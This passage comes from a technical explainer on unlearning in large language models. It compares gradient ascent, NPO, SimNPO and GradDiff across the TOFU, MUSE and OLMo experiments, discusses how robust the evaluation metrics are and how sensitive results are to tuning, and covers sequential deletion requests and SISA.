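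In a comparison on TOFU's standard 10% task, using Llama-2-7B-chat and three random seeds, GA and NPO gave similar results, with probabilities of 0.303 and 0.318 on the forget set and 0.331 and 0.353 on the retain set. GradDiff reached 0.448 on the forget set and 0.843 on the retain set. Of the three methods, only GradDiff includes retain data in its definition, and in this test that mattered far more than NPO's fading weight.

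The choice of forget set also mattered more than the choice between GA and NPO. Kim and colleagues' method prompts the model for information about a person, turns the replies into questions, and keeps those that the model answers consistently. Gradient ascent on these questions left a retain-set probability of 0.621, compared with 0.331 for TOFU's original questions. The forget-set probability was only a little higher than with TOFU's questions, at 0.372. The method requires many extra queries to the model, and uses GPT-4o to write the questions.

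The learning rate and the retain weight can change a result just as much, as they did in the SimNPO runs on LPF and the NPO runs on TOFU. A comparison between two losses therefore means little unless both were adequately tuned.

### Comparing methods at equal utility

Two unlearned models are hard to rank if one has forgotten more and the other has retained more. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) bring the models to the same level of retention before comparing how much they have forgotten. They measure both retention and forgetting by extraction strength. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer before it can complete the rest, its extraction strength on that answer is about $1 - 5/20 = 0.75$.

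The procedure has four steps:

1. Unlearn with the method under test, which gives parameters $\theta_u$.
2. Mix these with the original parameters: $\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_u$.
3. Find a mixture that restores extraction strength on the retained data to the chosen level while giving up as little forgetting as possible.
4. Compare the methods by their extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better.

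The four-word example roughly illustrates the second step. "Historical" has a probability of 0.90 in the early state and 0.01 in the late state. If the logits changed in proportion to the parameters, mixing the two states would give it a probability of 0.54 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 0.23 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Mixing therefore undoes some of the forgetting in exchange for utility.

Before this adjustment, ascent removed more and NPO retained more. Afterwards NPO performed better, so its advantage over plain ascent does not come only from forgetting less. But Wang and colleagues also found that, with careful tuning, older methods, including variants of GA, improved greatly and could surpass many newer ones. They suspect that some apparent progress in the field comes from forgetting too much or too little.

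The adjustment may understate how well ascent can perform, because it follows a straight line back from a model that may already have collapsed, whereas a developer could stop ascent earlier on its actual, curved path. The result also depends on measuring retention by exact wording, and it holds only for the retention level the tester picked. *GRU*, the gradient-projection paper, addresses this last limitation by repeating the comparison at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original retention. Its projection improved the results of both GA and NPO at all three levels.

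### Testing the metrics

*OpenUnlearning* puts nine methods and three benchmarks into one code base, which removes some accidental differences. NPO, for instance, previously had different formulations for TOFU and MUSE. A fair procedure still needs a trustworthy score, so the paper also tests twelve metrics on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B.

To test the metrics for faithfulness, they trained 30 models that had seen the forget-set facts in various forms and 30 that had not. The faithfulness score is the probability that a metric scores a random model from the first group higher than one from the second. To test robustness, they took about 400 unlearned models and excluded those that had lost more than 20% of their utility or had not forgotten enough. They then checked whether models that a metric had scored as "forgotten" still scored that way after 4-bit compression and relearning.

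| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to compression | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Min-K% attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Exact memorisation is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Extraction strength has the best overall score, which agrees with Wang and colleagues, who compared five metrics before and after four kinds of attack and found that the models' ranking changed least under extraction strength. TOFU's forget quality is based on the truth ratio and MUSE's PrivLeak on Min-K%, so both can show knowledge as gone when it is easy to recover. However, a low robustness score doesn't always mean the metric is poor. Wang and colleagues point out that a poor metric is hard to tell from a poor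 unlearning method because the same experiment involves both.

Training on the forget set teaches the facts to any model, including one that never knew them, so a rising score doesn't by itself prove that knowledge was hidden. The relearning test in *OpenUnlearning* controls for this, as the margin-cliff study did not, by dividing the retrained model's gain by the unlearned model's. If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the unlearned one 0.4, the score is 0.5. Without this control, the relearning results for NPO and RMU on WMDP are inconclusive about how much knowledge remained. The experiment in which a model relearned some facts and was tested on others is less open to this objection.

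### Ranking the methods

*OpenUnlearning* also compares eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of memorisation (higher means the model remembers less), privacy (how closely the model resembles the retrained one under four membership attacks) and utility. The last column shows the overall score without privacy, recalculated from the published scores.

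| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO leads overall, far ahead of NPO. Leaving out the privacy score reverses the order and puts GradDiff first. GradDiff and NPO removed more than the retrained model lacks, which raises their memorisation scores but lowers their privacy scores. If the aim is to match the retrained model, the overall ranking is the better guide and SimNPO's lead is real. Someone who wants to suppress hazardous knowledge might reasonably prefer the ranking without the privacy score.

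The tuning may have widened the gap. The developers chose settings by memorisation and utility alone, because the privacy score requires a retrained model, which wouldn't be available in practice. Choosing settings this way favours runs that forget too much, at least for methods that can do so. The developers warn that the selection rule can change the ranking considerably, and that a different ranking scheme gave very different results.

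Giving each method the same number of trials also doesn't tune them quite equally, because some methods have more settings. Twenty-seven trials are enough to try every combination of five values for each of two settings, which takes 25. SimNPO has five settings, including the learning rate and number of steps, and trying every combination of just two values for each would take 32.

### Forgetting a scientific claim

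In an August 2026 study, Paul and colleagues tested whether these methods remove a fact or only the answers to particular questions about it. They extracted claims from papers in the pretraining data of OLMo-3-7B, including papers that journals had since retracted. For each claim, GPT-5 wrote eight questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a reason supports an assertion. They split the questions into two sets covering the same claims, applied unlearning to one set, and tested the model on both.

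The table shows the percentage of exact answers for the computer-science claims, with all of OLMo's parameters trainable. The last column gives the reported settings.

| Method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions, same claims | Retained claims from cited papers | Epochs and learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | – |
| GradDiff | 55.6 | 87.1 | 93.0 | 50 at 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
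| SimNPO with retain loss | 64.7 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 30 at 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NPO with retain loss | 74.8 | 90.1 | 83.2 | 30 at 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

None of the methods removed the claims. In one GradDiff run on the same claims, the model got 68 of the 101 true-or-false questions used in unlearning wrong, which is worse than chance, but it got none of the 101 questions in the other set wrong. Because only two replies are plausible, lowering the probability of "True" raises that of "False", so the model had learned to contradict itself on particular wordings.

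GradDiff looks best here, but it was also trained the longest. Measured as epochs times learning rate, it received 1.7 times as much training as SimNPO and 3.3 times as much as NPO. The three methods rank in the same order by how much they forgot, so we can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the training. The settings also varied between question sets. To unlearn the other set, Paul and colleagues cut GradDiff from 50 epochs to 10 and SimNPO's retain weight from 4 to 0.25, although the claims were the same.

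Even the choice of which parameters to train made a large difference. NPO without a retain loss left OLMo with an MMLU score of 57.6% when all parameters were trained, but 39.4% with low-rank adapters. The adapter run also forgot more, so it seems to have taken the same process further.

On Llama-3-8B, forgetting did sometimes spread to the other questions. After NPO with a retain loss on one set of medical questions, exact answers on the other set fell from 56.5% to 15.4%. This drop may partly reflect broader damage to the model, because the same run lowered Llama's MMLU score by 17 points, and a model that had only lost the facts would still guess some true-or-false questions correctly. For OLMo's computer-science claims, forgetting spread more readily when the source paper had few citations. Paul and colleagues take citations as a rough sign of how often the pretraining data repeat a claim,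 so a rarely cited claim would be easier to remove.

### Repeated deletion requests

People ask for deletion at different times, so a developer may have to run unlearning on the same model repeatedly. Ren and colleagues list this among the practical gaps, and there are few measurements of it. In the sequential test on MUSE News, SimNPO kept outperforming NPO, but that doesn't show how either would perform after dozens of requests.

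NPO requires the developer to choose a reference model for each new request, a choice SimNPO avoids. If the developer keeps the original model, answers that earlier requests have already made less likely start with a weight below 1, and training may suppress them too little. If the developer uses the latest model, every request starts again with a weight of 1. In the one-example formula for NPO's drift, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $c\eta = 1$, a single run of 1,000 steps lowers the log-odds by 46. Ten requests of 100 steps, each with a new reference and all acting on the same shared feature, would lower them by 240. A KL retain loss measured against the latest model would also preserve any damage from earlier requests.

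Developers can instead prepare for deletion before training. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes SISA, which divides the training data into parts and saves checkpoints during training. After a deletion request, training resumes from a checkpoint that the deleted data had not yet influenced. This guarantees removal without a forget loss, but it requires storing many copies of the model and cannot be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way.
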